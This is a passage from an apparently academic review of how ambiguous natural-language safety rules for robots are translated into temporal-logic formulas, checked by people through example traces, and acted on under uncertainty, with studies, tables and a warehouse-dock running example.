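The first part covers runs in which x1 never exceeds 0.2 during the window. In the second part, "until" requires x1 to be at most 0.2 at every reading in the window before the 30 seconds start, so they can start only at the first reading above 0.2.

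Suppose x1 first exceeds 0.2 at 100 s:

| Behaviour of x2 | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 until 100 s, then falls steadily to 2.5 at 130 s | rejects | accepts |
| 0.4 for the first 30 s, then 3 for the rest of the run | accepts | rejects |

The corrected formula is based on the assumption that x2 must be at least 0.5 lower at the end of the 30 seconds. If the user wanted x2 to stay below 0.5 throughout, the last condition should be "always, for 30 s, x2 < 0.5".

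The two errors in the printed formula have different causes. "Decrease 0.5" was still ambiguous, and the detectors missed it. The starting time was clear by then, but the last model mistranslated it. ClarifySTL rechecks the English after every answer but has no similar loop for checking the finished formula. Back-translation could also have helped. Translated back into English, the second half of the printed formula means that x2 is below 0.5 for the first 30 seconds, which is not what the user asked for.

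### Declining doubtful translations

SCP-NL2TL, the system from Wang and colleagues, uses back-translation in this way. It takes a formula from any translator and either accepts or withholds it, based on two measures of uncertainty, each between 0 and 1.

For the first measure, GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates from 0 to 100 how well the result matches the original sentence in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average rating, expressed as a fraction. In one example the ratings are 95, 70, 40 and 68, so the score is 0.32. For the second measure, the translator produces five formulas, and the score is 1 minus the share in the largest group of equivalent ones. If four of the five agree, the score is 0.2. The system averages the two measures, so a formula with these scores would get 0.26.

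A threshold on this average decides which formulas to accept. Wang and colleagues set it with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to limit errors on new ones. Take n sentences with reference formulas, and let N(τ) be the number of wrong translations with scores at or below τ. The system uses the largest τ for which

(N(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the risk budget, the largest share of sentences that may end in an accepted error. With 200 sentences and a budget of 10%, the rule allows 19 accepted errors, because (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10% and (20 + 1)/(200 + 1) is over.

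The guarantee follows from counting. The new sentence and the 200 old ones make 201. If the system accepts a wrong translation of the new sentence, that translation must be among the 20 wrong translations with the lowest scores. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to have one of those 20 translations, so the chance that the system accepts a wrong translation of it is at most 20/201.

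The number of translations the system can accept within the budget depends on how well the score separates correct translations from wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

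The table gives results for a 10% budget. SpaTiaL is a temporal logic for spatial relations between objects, and the SpaTiaL translator had special training for the task:

| Score | STL: AUROC | STL: accepted | SpaTiaL: AUROC | SpaTiaL: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of five translations | 0.655 | 0% | 0.867 | 85.7% |
| Back-translation | 0.634 | 28.0% | 0.871 | 74.8% |
| Average of both | 0.706 | 34.7% | 0.920 | 88.9% |

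On STL, each signal alone puts a wrong and a correct translation in the wrong order about one time in three. The first row is zero because the model can look certain when it is wrong. Even accepting only unanimous results would let through roughly 160 wrong formulas among the 600 calibration sentences, and the budget allows 59, so the rule accepts nothing.

The 10% budget counts accepted errors as a share of all sentences, including those the system declined. If the system accepts 34.7% of the sentences and accepted errors make up 10% of the total, 29% of the formulas that reach the robot are wrong. That is better than the translator's 48% error rate on its own, but far from safe. Accepting a random 21% of the translations would also have stayed within the budget, while a perfect score could have let the system accept 62%. For LTL, where the translator got at least half of the sentences wrong,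 the system declined everything at this budget.

### Asking about one symbol at a time

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to decide when to ask the user. It builds a formula one piece at a time. At each step it queries GPT-4o ten times for the next operator or predicate, merges answers that mean the same, and keeps every answer whose share of the valid answers reaches a cut-off. In one example, "pick up the red box" has a 75% share and "pick up the green bottle" has 25%. With a cut-off of 30% the system would continue with the red box, and with 20% it would keep both.

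If more than one answer remains, a second model, DeepSeek v3, repeats the procedure, and the system keeps only the answers that both models support. If several remain, the user chooses. The cut-off comes from 200 tasks with known formulas. For a target of 95%, it has to be low enough that both models would have kept the correct answer at every step in at least 191 of those tasks. This guarantees that at least 95% of new formulas will be correct, provided that new tasks come from the same source and users choose the correct answer when they see it.

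| Target | Correct formulas | Tasks with a question to the user | The same without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

The user has to answer far fewer questions with the second model, but these tasks were all about delivery and transport. When Sundarsingh and colleagues kept the same calibration but switched to communication, conversation and exploration tasks, only 84.5% of the formulas were correct, against a target of 99%. The system asked the user for help in 6% of these tasks, so it made most of the extra errors without asking.

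### Whose reading counts as correct

Both guarantees limit how often a formula differs from a reference formula. But an ambiguous sentence has no single correct formula, as the scoring of benchmarks showed, so each guarantee depends on whose reading was used as the reference.

In an example from Sundarsingh and colleagues' data, a robot must avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering pass 4 from house 4 to office 1". Their reference formula lets the delivery happen at any time, but the sentence could also mean that the delivery starts only once the robot has reached street 4. They count a formula with the second meaning as incorrect because it isn't what they had in mind, and they warn that translation may get worse if the eventual user reads such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration tasks. If both models prefer that person's reading at every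 step, the system won't ask the user.

The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used contains 114 instructions that each appear with conflicting reference formulas, so any translation of one of these will conflict with at least one reference. Even their example of a rightly declined translation is debatable. The instruction says that if one condition holds then a second must hold, and that "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". GPT-5.2's formula applies the whole if–then rule between 3 and 12 time units from the start. The reference formula applies the rule permanently and requires the second condition to hold from 3 to 12 units after the first. If "this scenario" means the whole if–then rule, the system declined the better translation.

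An engineer could bring the guarantee closer to what speakers mean by calibrating with rules from the dock's own foremen, after each foreman has explained what they meant. The limit would then apply to disagreements with the foremen, averaged over all their rules. But if nine foremen use "the edge" to mean the drop and a tenth uses it to mean the yellow line, the system could get the tenth foreman's rule wrong every time and still keep the average within a 10% limit.

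## Whether people can check the translated rule

The tenth foreman could still catch the mistake by reading the finished formula and rejecting it. Papers on temporal logic often assume that people can do this. Every part of "always (distance to the drop > 1 m)" refers to something on the dock, unlike the thousands of numbers in a neural network, which mean nothing individually.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence behind the assumption that people can understand formal rules. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that made this claim. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none used that research in its method. None had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a formula.

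### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, and counted 13 of the 62 as familiar with the subject. Each participant worked through 30 problems. A problem consisted of a map divided into squares and an STL formula that restricted how the blue team could move. Blue wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

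- Every plan that obeys the formula wins.
- No plan can obey the formula.
- Some plan that obeys the formula loses.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the formulas were valid, so a person who approved every formula without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants approved the formula more often than not, both when it was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. For a safety rule, wrongly approving a formula is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved formula lets the robot do harm.

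The participants saw the formulas as symbols, as indented English text, and as a decision tree. Many preferred the English, but accuracy did not clearly differ between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem.

On average, participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident throughout, with no detectable difference between their right and wrong answers. An engineer will therefore learn little by asking a colleague how sure they are.

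### How much of this applies to a short rule

The formulas in the game had between 17 and 49 symbols, while "always (d > 1)" has a handful. Longer formulas weren't clearly harder within that range, but the experiment didn't test much shorter ones. The participants were also new to the game and earned a bonus of 67 cents per correct answer, whereas a foreman knows the dock and has more at stake. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots.

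The bigger difference is that participants in the game had to consider every plan a formula allowed on a particular map, while the foreman has to decide whether the formula matches the rule. That seems easier, but the foreman also has to consider what else the formula allows, because a formula can match the words and still allow something the speaker would never accept. For example, RoboGuard's "always (not go to the person)" is short and reads well, but it lets the robot pass the person at any distance.

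Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to help people with this step. In their version of the game, 55 people each judged ten formulas and could answer only valid or invalid. One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw example runs that obeyed the formula. They needed three winning runs to call it valid, or one losing run to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program checked that each run obeyed the formula.

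| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance, so drawing doubled the time for little or no benefit. Guessing between two answers already gives 50%, which may partly explain why the scores are higher than in the first experiment. In the group without feedback, 34% of the drawn runs broke the formula they were supposed to obey. One participant reported imagining a robot that was trying to get caught. This is the right approach because a formula can still be invalid after three winning runs, and a single losing run is enough to prove that it is.

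### What people get wrong in short formulas

The study of LTL misunderstandings by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), cited earlier for its finding on the two kinds of "until", also provides evidence on shorter formulas. The project began when two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed it.

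They collected answers in four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered translation questions, which helped to show where people go wrong. The later rounds used a selection of the most revealing questions:

| Round | Participants | Wrong, English into LTL | Wrong, LTL into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 | 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 28% | 15% |
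| 4 | 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The next table shows five of the common errors, with dock conditions in place of the study's coloured lights:

| Error | Formula | What the person wanted or assumed | What the formula means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | always (if the alarm sounds, the robot is parked) | Once the alarm has sounded, the robot stays parked for good | The robot may drive off when the alarm stops |
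| Weak "until" | (not in the bay) until (light is green) | The light may stay red forever | The light must turn green at some point |
| Exclusive "until" | (motor on) until (at the truck) | The motor goes off on arrival | The motor may keep running |
| Loose "eventually" | eventually (horn sounds and, from the next step, never sounds again) | The horn sounds exactly once | The horn may sound any number of times before the last |
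| Wrong moment | eventually (robot stops and horn sounds) | The robot stops and then the horn sounds | Both happen in the same step |

When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out "always". Two researchers in formal methods, as well as 15 students, made an error with "eventually", which allows the horn to sound more than once. A formula that requires exactly one blast is "(no horn) until (horn sounds and, from the next step, never sounds again)".

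People found reading formulas clearly easier than writing them, which helps a foreman who only has to approve what a program wrote. Even so, people with training in LTL misread between 15% and 24% of one-line formulas. The reading scores may also overstate how well people understood the formulas, because someone who translates "Red until Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" gets full marks without showing which meaning of "until" they have in mind.

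This is also a reason to be cautious about showing people the English version of a formula. Back-translation can help a program compare formulas, but suppose the user wrote "Keep the motor on until you reach the truck" and the program returns "The motor is on until the robot is at the truck." The user will approve it because the two sentences are nearly the same, yet the motor may still be running when the robot arrives.

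### Showing what the robot would do

A person can also judge a run of the robot without seeing any formula. The rule about the forklift strip, "Don't stay in the zone for more than 5 seconds," could mean 5 seconds per visit or 5 seconds in total across all visits. Suppose a screen shows the robot in the zone from 10 s to 13 s and again from 14 s to 17 s. This run is allowed under the first reading, because each visit lasts 3 seconds, but not under the second, because the visits add up to 6 seconds. To choose between the readings, the foreman only has to say whether the run was acceptable.

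A program can find such a trace by searching for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other.

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, built a system called LtlTalk on this idea. Its simulated robot moves over wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured shapes. When a user types a command the system doesn't know, such as "take one red item from (7,4)", the user steers the robot through one example. The system then makes two assumptions about the user:

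- The user stopped as soon as the task was done, so every shorter version of the run is a failure.
- The user did no unnecessary work, so a run that picks up fewer items than the example is also a failure.

In this way, one good example yields a set of bad ones. A solver looks for small formulas that accept the good run and reject the bad ones, and it prefers formulas whose parts resemble words in the command. For the red item, it found four candidates. Three required the robot to take either one red item, one item of any colour, or every red item at that place. The fourth also required it to cross a wet tile first.

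LtlTalk then showed the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejected this, which eliminated "one item of any colour". Next, it showed the robot taking one of two red items without crossing water. The user accepted, and only the correct formula was left. The system keeps the runs short and the scenes simple, which makes it less likely that a user rejects a run for an unrelated reason.

In tests on ten tasks, LtlTalk usually needed fewer than four such questions and less than 20 seconds. Gavran and colleagues wrote the tasks and the target formulas themselves. LtlTalk handles only tasks that the robot can finish, including some with a temporary ban, such as reaching a place while staying dry. It can't learn "Don't get near the edge", because the robot never finishes obeying that rule. The assumption about stopping early makes no sense for such a rule either, since a robot that hasn't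 moved is already obeying it.

### Sixteen questions about deliveries

A newer method covers permanent bans as well. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, presented a program that learns a formula from a "teacher" who labels traces as acceptable or not. It uses a version of LTL for runs that end, and works like this:

1. The teacher labels some initial traces, ten in most of the experiments.
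2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size and keeps those that agree with every label.
3. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
4. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a trace on which the guess and the rival disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival without a question.
5. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the guess was wrong, the rival takes its place.
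6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until no rival is left.

In their main example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery, with no second pickup in between:

always (if pickup, then from the next step (no pickup) until delivery)

The run began with one acceptable trace, a pickup followed by a delivery, and one unacceptable trace, a pickup and a delivery in the same step. The program also prompted for any missing requirement, and the answer was that a delivery should follow a pickup. It used this hint to choose which formulas to try first. Later, its candidate formula required a delivery at some step after every pickup. This formula and the correct one gave different results for the trace pickup, pickup, delivery. The teacher rejected that trace, so the program switched to the correct formula. It finished after 16 labelled traces, including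 the first two, compared with 20 without the hint.

If the teacher's rule is on the list, and the program always finds a separating trace when there is one, the method is guaranteed to end with a formula equivalent to that rule. This is because each answer removes at least one meaning from the list, and correct answers never remove the right one. With four distinct meanings, three questions are therefore always enough.

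One answer usually eliminates many formulas at once, so the program usually needs far fewer questions than this limit, which would be useless for a list with a million meanings. Roy and Huang tested 20 rules on traces in which three conditions could switch on and off freely. The program identified the rule in all 100 runs, asking an average of 6.2 further questions after the first ten traces. More complex rules needed more questions, and the longest run needed 32 labels in total. On 16 rules in four simulated environments, where the program showed only traces that could really happen, it asked an average of 2.5 further questions.

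Whether a check exposes a wrong formula depends heavily on the choice of traces. Another version of the program asked fewer questions because it stopped if none of the three top-ranked rivals produced a question. In the simulated environments, it often ended with a wrong formula. When Roy and Huang checked these formulas on random runs, 60 runs exposed only three of the 135 wrong results, and 300 runs exposed 21. Watching a robot do its ordinary work for a week would probably have the same weakness, because the situations in which a wrong formula matters may rarely come up.

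### A teacher who never makes a mistake

The teacher in these experiments was a program that applied the correct formula to each trace, so it never mislabeled one. Roy and Huang leave tests with human users and wrong labels to future work. A single wrong label permanently eliminates the correct formula. If a person labels each trace correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 16 right is 44%.

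Wrong hints can also do damage when the program uses them to narrow the list of rivals. On freely varying traces, they cut the share of successful runs from 100% to 74% for one type of hint and 58% for another. They did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rivals to try first.

The correct rule also has to be on the list. The rules in the tests had at most seven parts, counting each condition and operator as one, and the program was given the size of each rule to within one part. Raising the limit from eight parts to nine increased the run time from eight seconds to about 70, with 31.4 million formulas on the list. The logic also has no units such as metres or seconds, so durations have to be written as steps. With steps of one second, the first reading of the forklift rule becomes "always (outside the zone now, or at the next step, or at the one after that …)", up to five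 steps ahead, which takes 17 parts to write out in full.

If the intended rule isn't on the list, the program gives no warning. It shows people only traces on which its guess and a rival disagree, so either answer leaves one of the two on the list. Suppose the forklift list contains only the two readings, and the foreman rejects the trace with two visits a second apart because a forklift driver would have had to wait the whole time. His answer rules out the reading in which the clock restarts, so the program returns the one in which the clock adds up all visits.

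The foreman might be happy for the robot to spend three seconds in the zone at 9 a.m. and another three at 4 p.m., but the returned formula forbids this. The foreman wants something in between, perhaps a clock that restarts after a minute outside the zone. The program never shows the trace that would reveal the mismatch, because by then it has no other candidate formula left to compare. An optional final check on random traces might catch the error if one of them contains two short visits.

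### Tests with people

Prasad, Austen and colleagues designed a related system, PICK, with such mistakes in mind, and human users have tried it. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* describes the system. A language model turns an English description into several candidate formulas, about four by default. PICK can add variants that reflect known misunderstandings. For "motor on until at the truck", the variants differ in whether the motor must go off at the truck. Adding variants helps when the model always picks the same reading. The user then sees two examples at a time and accepts each, rejects it or marks it as unsure.

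A candidate drops out only after two answers against it. In early trials one was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. With the higher limit, the share who did so fell by an average of 27%. To win, a candidate also needs at least one accepted example in its favour, so it can't win merely because the user rejected all the others.

For the forklift rule, PICK's scoring would lead to a better result. The foreman's rejection of the two visits a second apart would count once against the clock that restarts, and his acceptance of the morning and afternoon visits would count once against the clock that adds up. Another pair of answers like these would eliminate both, and PICK would report that no candidate fits. The foreman still wouldn't have a formula, but the robot wouldn't get a wrong one.

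Prasad and colleagues tested the system on text patterns, access-control policies and LTL. For text patterns and access policies, users were significantly more accurate with examples than when they inspected the candidates directly. On LTL, newcomers did as well as participants with training. That is encouraging, but trained people are a modest standard, because the students in Greenman and colleagues' later rounds got 47% of their formulas wrong.

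According to *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides on the project by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), the LTL participants had essentially no knowledge of the logic and judged only traces. The median number of judgements was eight with three candidates, ten with seven and 13 with nine, so tripling the candidates less than doubled the judgements. The candidates came from formulas that people had written in the earlier studies of misunderstandings, so the correct one was probably among them. If a foreman had an unusual rule, the candidates might not include the correct formula.

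The way the program displays a trace also affects how easily people can understand it. When Greenman and colleagues printed traces as rows of letters, the notation confused people in 13 responses, and the researchers switched to pictures in the next round. An animation of the dock would probably be even easier to understand.

### Traces near the threshold

Examples work less well when the candidates differ only in a number. In any trace that separates "always (d > 0.6)" from "always (d > 0.9)", the robot has to come to a distance of more than 0.6 m but no more than 0.9 m. If that is a borderline case of "near", the foreman may accept the trace one day and reject it the next. Roy and Huang's program would treat the first answer as final. In PICK the foreman can answer "unsure", which is more honest but rules out neither candidate.

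A large error in the threshold is much easier to spot. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people traces that only just satisfy a formula, which a program can find with STL's robustness score. They haven't tested this, but it would help the engineer who typed 0.2 when the foreman meant a metre. The foreman would see the robot driving 21 cm from the drop and object at once.

If the formula is stricter than the foreman intended, the program has to show a trace that only just violates it. Suppose the engineer typed 1 m and the foreman meant 0.2 m. A robot driving 1.01 m from the drop looks fine, so the foreman will notice the error only when shown that the formula forbids driving 0.99 m from it.

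## Acting when the meaning stays unsettled

The foreman may answer "unsure" to every trace near the threshold, or may have gone home before anybody asks, and the parcels still have to reach the truck. A cautious engineer might then forbid every state that any reading of the rule forbids. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The enlarged avoid set contains the one the foreman meant.
2. Enlarging it costs only some efficiency, such as a longer route.
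3. The robot can still comply.

If all three hold, the robot obeys the foreman whatever the foreman meant, at a small price.

### Missing readings and duties to act

If three readings of a pure prohibition forbid the sets F1, F2 and F3, a robot that never enters their union never enters any of them. The engineer calculates the union by taking the smallest value of the three functions l at each state. Feng and colleagues already use this formula to combine separate rules.

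The engineer has to form the union of the readings' avoid sets before calculating the backward reachable tube. Suppose a robot is too close to a pillar to stop but can still swerve past it on either side. One reading forbids the floor on the left, and another forbids the floor on the right. The robot can't obey both readings, but it can still obey either one alone, so it is outside both tubes, and two filters calculated separately would detect no danger.

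The argument also requires the engineer's list to include the intended reading. Suppose the engineer lists 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m from the drop, but the foreman meant 1.5 m from the yellow line, which is half a metre in front of the drop. The correct distance from the drop is then 2 m, so the union of the listed avoid sets leaves half a metre of forbidden floor open.

Rules that also require action cause a different problem, because a robot that avoids every zone forbidden by any reading can fail to do what the rule requires. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot, "Keep clear of the exit but stay with the patient." "Clear" could mean 1 m or 2 m from the door, and "with" means within 1 m. The patient walks up to the door and stops 0.5 m from it. If the nurse meant 1 m, the robot can follow the rule by standing just behind the patient, 1.2 m from the door. But if it keeps 2 m from the door to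 satisfy both readings, it is at least 1.5 m from the patient and breaks the rule.

The engineer could turn the duty into a prohibition by also forbidding every position more than 1 m from the patient. The union would then contain the avoid set the nurse meant, but also the rest of the floor, because every position within 1 m of the patient is within 1.5 m of the door.

### When the larger set leaves no room

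A larger avoid set often causes only a detour. On the dock, though, any threshold above 1.4 m closes the passage to the truck. The resulting delay is a nuisance if the cargo is shoes, but it can endanger a patient if the cargo is blood for an operation.

The robot may also be in the passage when a 1.5 m threshold takes effect, and so already be in the avoid set. The filter's emergency action, which raises V as fast as possible, would push the robot against the wall and hold it there. Driving out of the passage doesn't raise V, because the smallest margin along the way can't exceed the margin at the start. The engineer needs a separate instruction for this case, such as letting the robot finish the trip under the old threshold.

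Two enlarged rules can also conflict. Suppose the robot, which is 0.6 m wide, drives along an aisle 3 m wide, with the drop on one side and a packing bench on the other. The foreman wants it near neither. That leaves 2.4 m to divide between the two sides:

| Distance from the drop | Distance from the bench | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | none |

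The robot can obey the strictest reading of either rule but not of both. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner finds no solution when a translator turns several loose rules into rigid formulas that contradict each other.

A planner that finds no solution can report the failure, but a filter still has to send the motors a command. The calculation in Feng and colleagues returns the trajectory with the best worst-case margin it has found, even if that margin is negative. In the aisle, this keeps the robot in the middle, 1.2 m from each side, so it breaks both enlarged rules by 0.3 m. That would be a fair compromise if the two rules were equally important, but being 0.3 m too close to a drop is worse than being the same distance too close to a bench.

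### Planning with several readings at once

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, give each candidate formula a probability of being the true one. They then compare four goals for a planner:

| Goal | What the planner does | Where they recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfies the most probable formula and ignores the rest | A few formulas dominate and computing time is short |
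| Maximum coverage | Satisfies as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities | Different experts supplied the formulas |
| Minimum regret | Adds each satisfied formula's probability, subtracts each violated one's, and maximises the total | A program inferred the formulas from demonstrations |
| Chance constrained | Keeps the most probable formulas until they add up to at least 1 − δ, then applies minimum regret to those | A few formulas dominate and computing time is short |

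The total in the third row equals twice the probability that the run satisfies the true formula, minus one. "Minimum regret" therefore means choosing the plan most likely to satisfy the true formula, without considering how bad a mistake would be.

The goals lead to different plans when no run can satisfy every formula. In one example, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the robot from visiting a place, and a third with probability 0.8 requires it to go there. Maximum coverage counts formulas, so it satisfies the two improbable ones, while minimum regret satisfies the probable one. Counting is particularly risky if the formulas come from a translator, which might return two slight variants of one reading and only one version of the other.

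Shah and colleagues tested three of the goals on a robot arm that set a dinner table with eight objects. The arm had to place a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order. A program had inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most probable.

| Goal | Formulas used | Robot runs with a violation | Simulated runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
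| Most likely | 1 | 8 of 20 | 10,080 of 20,000 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20,000 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20,000 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20,000 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, so a robot that followed it broke that constraint about half the time in simulation. With δ at 0.3, the planner dropped the true formula, but its runs still nearly always satisfied that formula, presumably because the three remaining formulas together contained the constraint that the most probable one lacked. An incomplete list of readings is therefore less dangerous when the listed readings share constraints with the missing reading.

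Caution made the robot less flexible. Of the 6,720 valid orders for the eight objects, the simulated robot used 1,962 under minimum regret and 4,882 with δ at 0.3. This hardly matters on a dinner table, since even the strictest order lets the robot finish.

### Three candidates for "near"

On the dock, the strictest reading can stop the delivery. Suppose "near the edge" means 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m, and the engineer's credences in these readings (degrees of belief, written as probabilities) are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the robot drives as close to the edge as its threshold allows, the choices compare as follows:

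| Policy | Threshold | Chance of breaking the foreman's rule | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reading | 0.5 m | 50% | open |
| At most a 20% chance of violation | 1.0 m | 20% | open |
| Union of all readings | 1.5 m | 0% | closed |

Maximum coverage and minimum regret also both give 1.5 m, because a robot that keeps this distance satisfies all three formulas. They could give a different result only if the formulas also required the robot to make the delivery.

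The most likely reading is the worst choice for this trip. A threshold of 1.0 m also keeps the passage open and is wrong less than half as often.

Choosing between 1.0 m and 1.5 m requires comparing the harm of a failed delivery with the harm of a broken rule. If a failed delivery counts as a loss of 1 and a broken rule as a loss of c, the average loss is 0.2c with the 1.0 m threshold and 1 with the 1.5 m threshold, so the smaller threshold is better if c is below 5. A 20% cap leaves out this comparison and would permit the same risk whether a violation meant a scratched wheel or a parcel falling on somebody's head.

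The cap is also sensitive to small changes in credence. If the credence in 1.5 m rises from 0.20 to 0.21, at the expense of the others, the cap requires 1.5 m and the passage closes. The version in Shah and colleagues can be stricter than the cap requires, because it keeps formulas in order of probability, highest first. With credences of 0.15 in 0.5 m, 0.65 in 1.0 m and 0.20 in 1.5 m, it would keep the 1.0 m and 1.5 m formulas and so choose 1.5 m. A distance of 1.0 m would be enough, because it also satisfies the 0.5 m formula and the two credences total 80%.

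The engineer can use different thresholds in different places. The robot could keep 1.5 m from the edge wherever there is room and about 1.3 m in the passage. The chance of breaking the rule at some point would remain 20%, since a single second at 1.3 m violates "always (d > 1.5)". But the robot would spend much less time too close to the edge, and would be only about 0.2 m too close.

### Where the credences could come from

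Parser scores can't supply these credences, because they don't measure what the speaker wants. Shah and colleagues mention demonstrations and expert opinions as sources. If the foreman steers the robot past the edge ten times and comes as close as 1.1 m, that is strong evidence against 1.5 m. It barely helps to decide between 0.5 m and 1.0 m, because people often keep farther away than a rule requires.

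Another option is to ask a language model for credences. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) prompts a model to score each possible behaviour by its probability given the user's instruction, with the scores adding up to 1. These scores have the form of credences, but someone would have to check them against what speakers turned out to mean. The guarantee from Sundarsingh and colleagues doesn't supply credences either, because it concerns the share of correct formulas over many tasks, not the chance that this foreman meant 1.0 m.

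Records from the dock would be better. Suppose the engineer asked foremen what they meant on 50 past occasions, and ten of the answers were 1.5 m. That gives the credence of 0.2, but the sample is compatible with a true share between about 11% and 33%. The 20% cap lies inside this range, so 50 answers aren't enough to decide whether the passage should be open. And if a foreman never had a number in mind, the credences can only describe what the foreman would say when asked.

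### When a question is worth its cost

Service robots have mostly handled ambiguous requests by asking, according to *PARAssist* (2026). Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, works out when this pays. The system estimates how probable it is that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and combines these probabilities with costs set by the operator:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
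|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

Derner proves that asking is the best choice only if the loss from the question itself, plus the expected loss of the decision after the answer, is lower than the expected loss of acting or refusing now. On the dock, if a broken rule counts as a loss of 3 and a failed delivery as a loss of 1, the best choice without an answer is the 1.0 m threshold, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With an answer, the robot fails to deliver only if the foreman says 1.5 m, so the expected loss is 0.2. The question is therefore worth asking if it adds a loss of less than 0.4.

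In tests with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step, CATWAY's average cost on household instructions was 0.28. Simpler methods, including a prompt that stated the cost table, averaged between 0.57 and 0.83. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The tests used written scenes and did not involve a robot.

CATWAY starts with a vote, in which the model classifies the instruction ten times. Derner found that a vote alone can fail even when unanimous. With the costs above, ten votes for "clear" lead to execution only if past data put the probability that the instruction is clear above about 89%. In two of the six model set-ups, the probability didn't reach that level, so a system that used only the vote never executed a clear instruction. CATWAY avoids this by also having the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is.

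The wording of a question also affects how much time and effort it takes to get a useful answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that questions people find hard to answer can produce wrong or uncertain replies, which lead to more questions. The foreman can answer "May I use the passage by the wall?" more easily than a question about metres.

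### When stopping is dangerous

Derner's table gives a question the same penalty wherever the robot waits for the answer, but waiting can itself break a safety rule. The dock robot can wait at its charger all afternoon without getting near the edge, but it breaks the five-second rule if it waits in the forklift strip. The hospital robot breaks its rule if it stops to ask while the patient walks away.

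Self-driving cars generally stop when they are uncertain, Fortune (2025) reports. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came in at once that some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it gave the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

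A small excess of questions is enough to cause such a backlog. If a team can answer 120 questions an hour and 150 arrive each hour, 60 are waiting after two hours, and the next car waits half an hour. The quality of the answers also matters. US senator Markey (2026) found that companies' standards and qualifications for these remote helpers vary widely.

A stopped car can also endanger people who have nothing to do with its trip. *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, a statement by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters.

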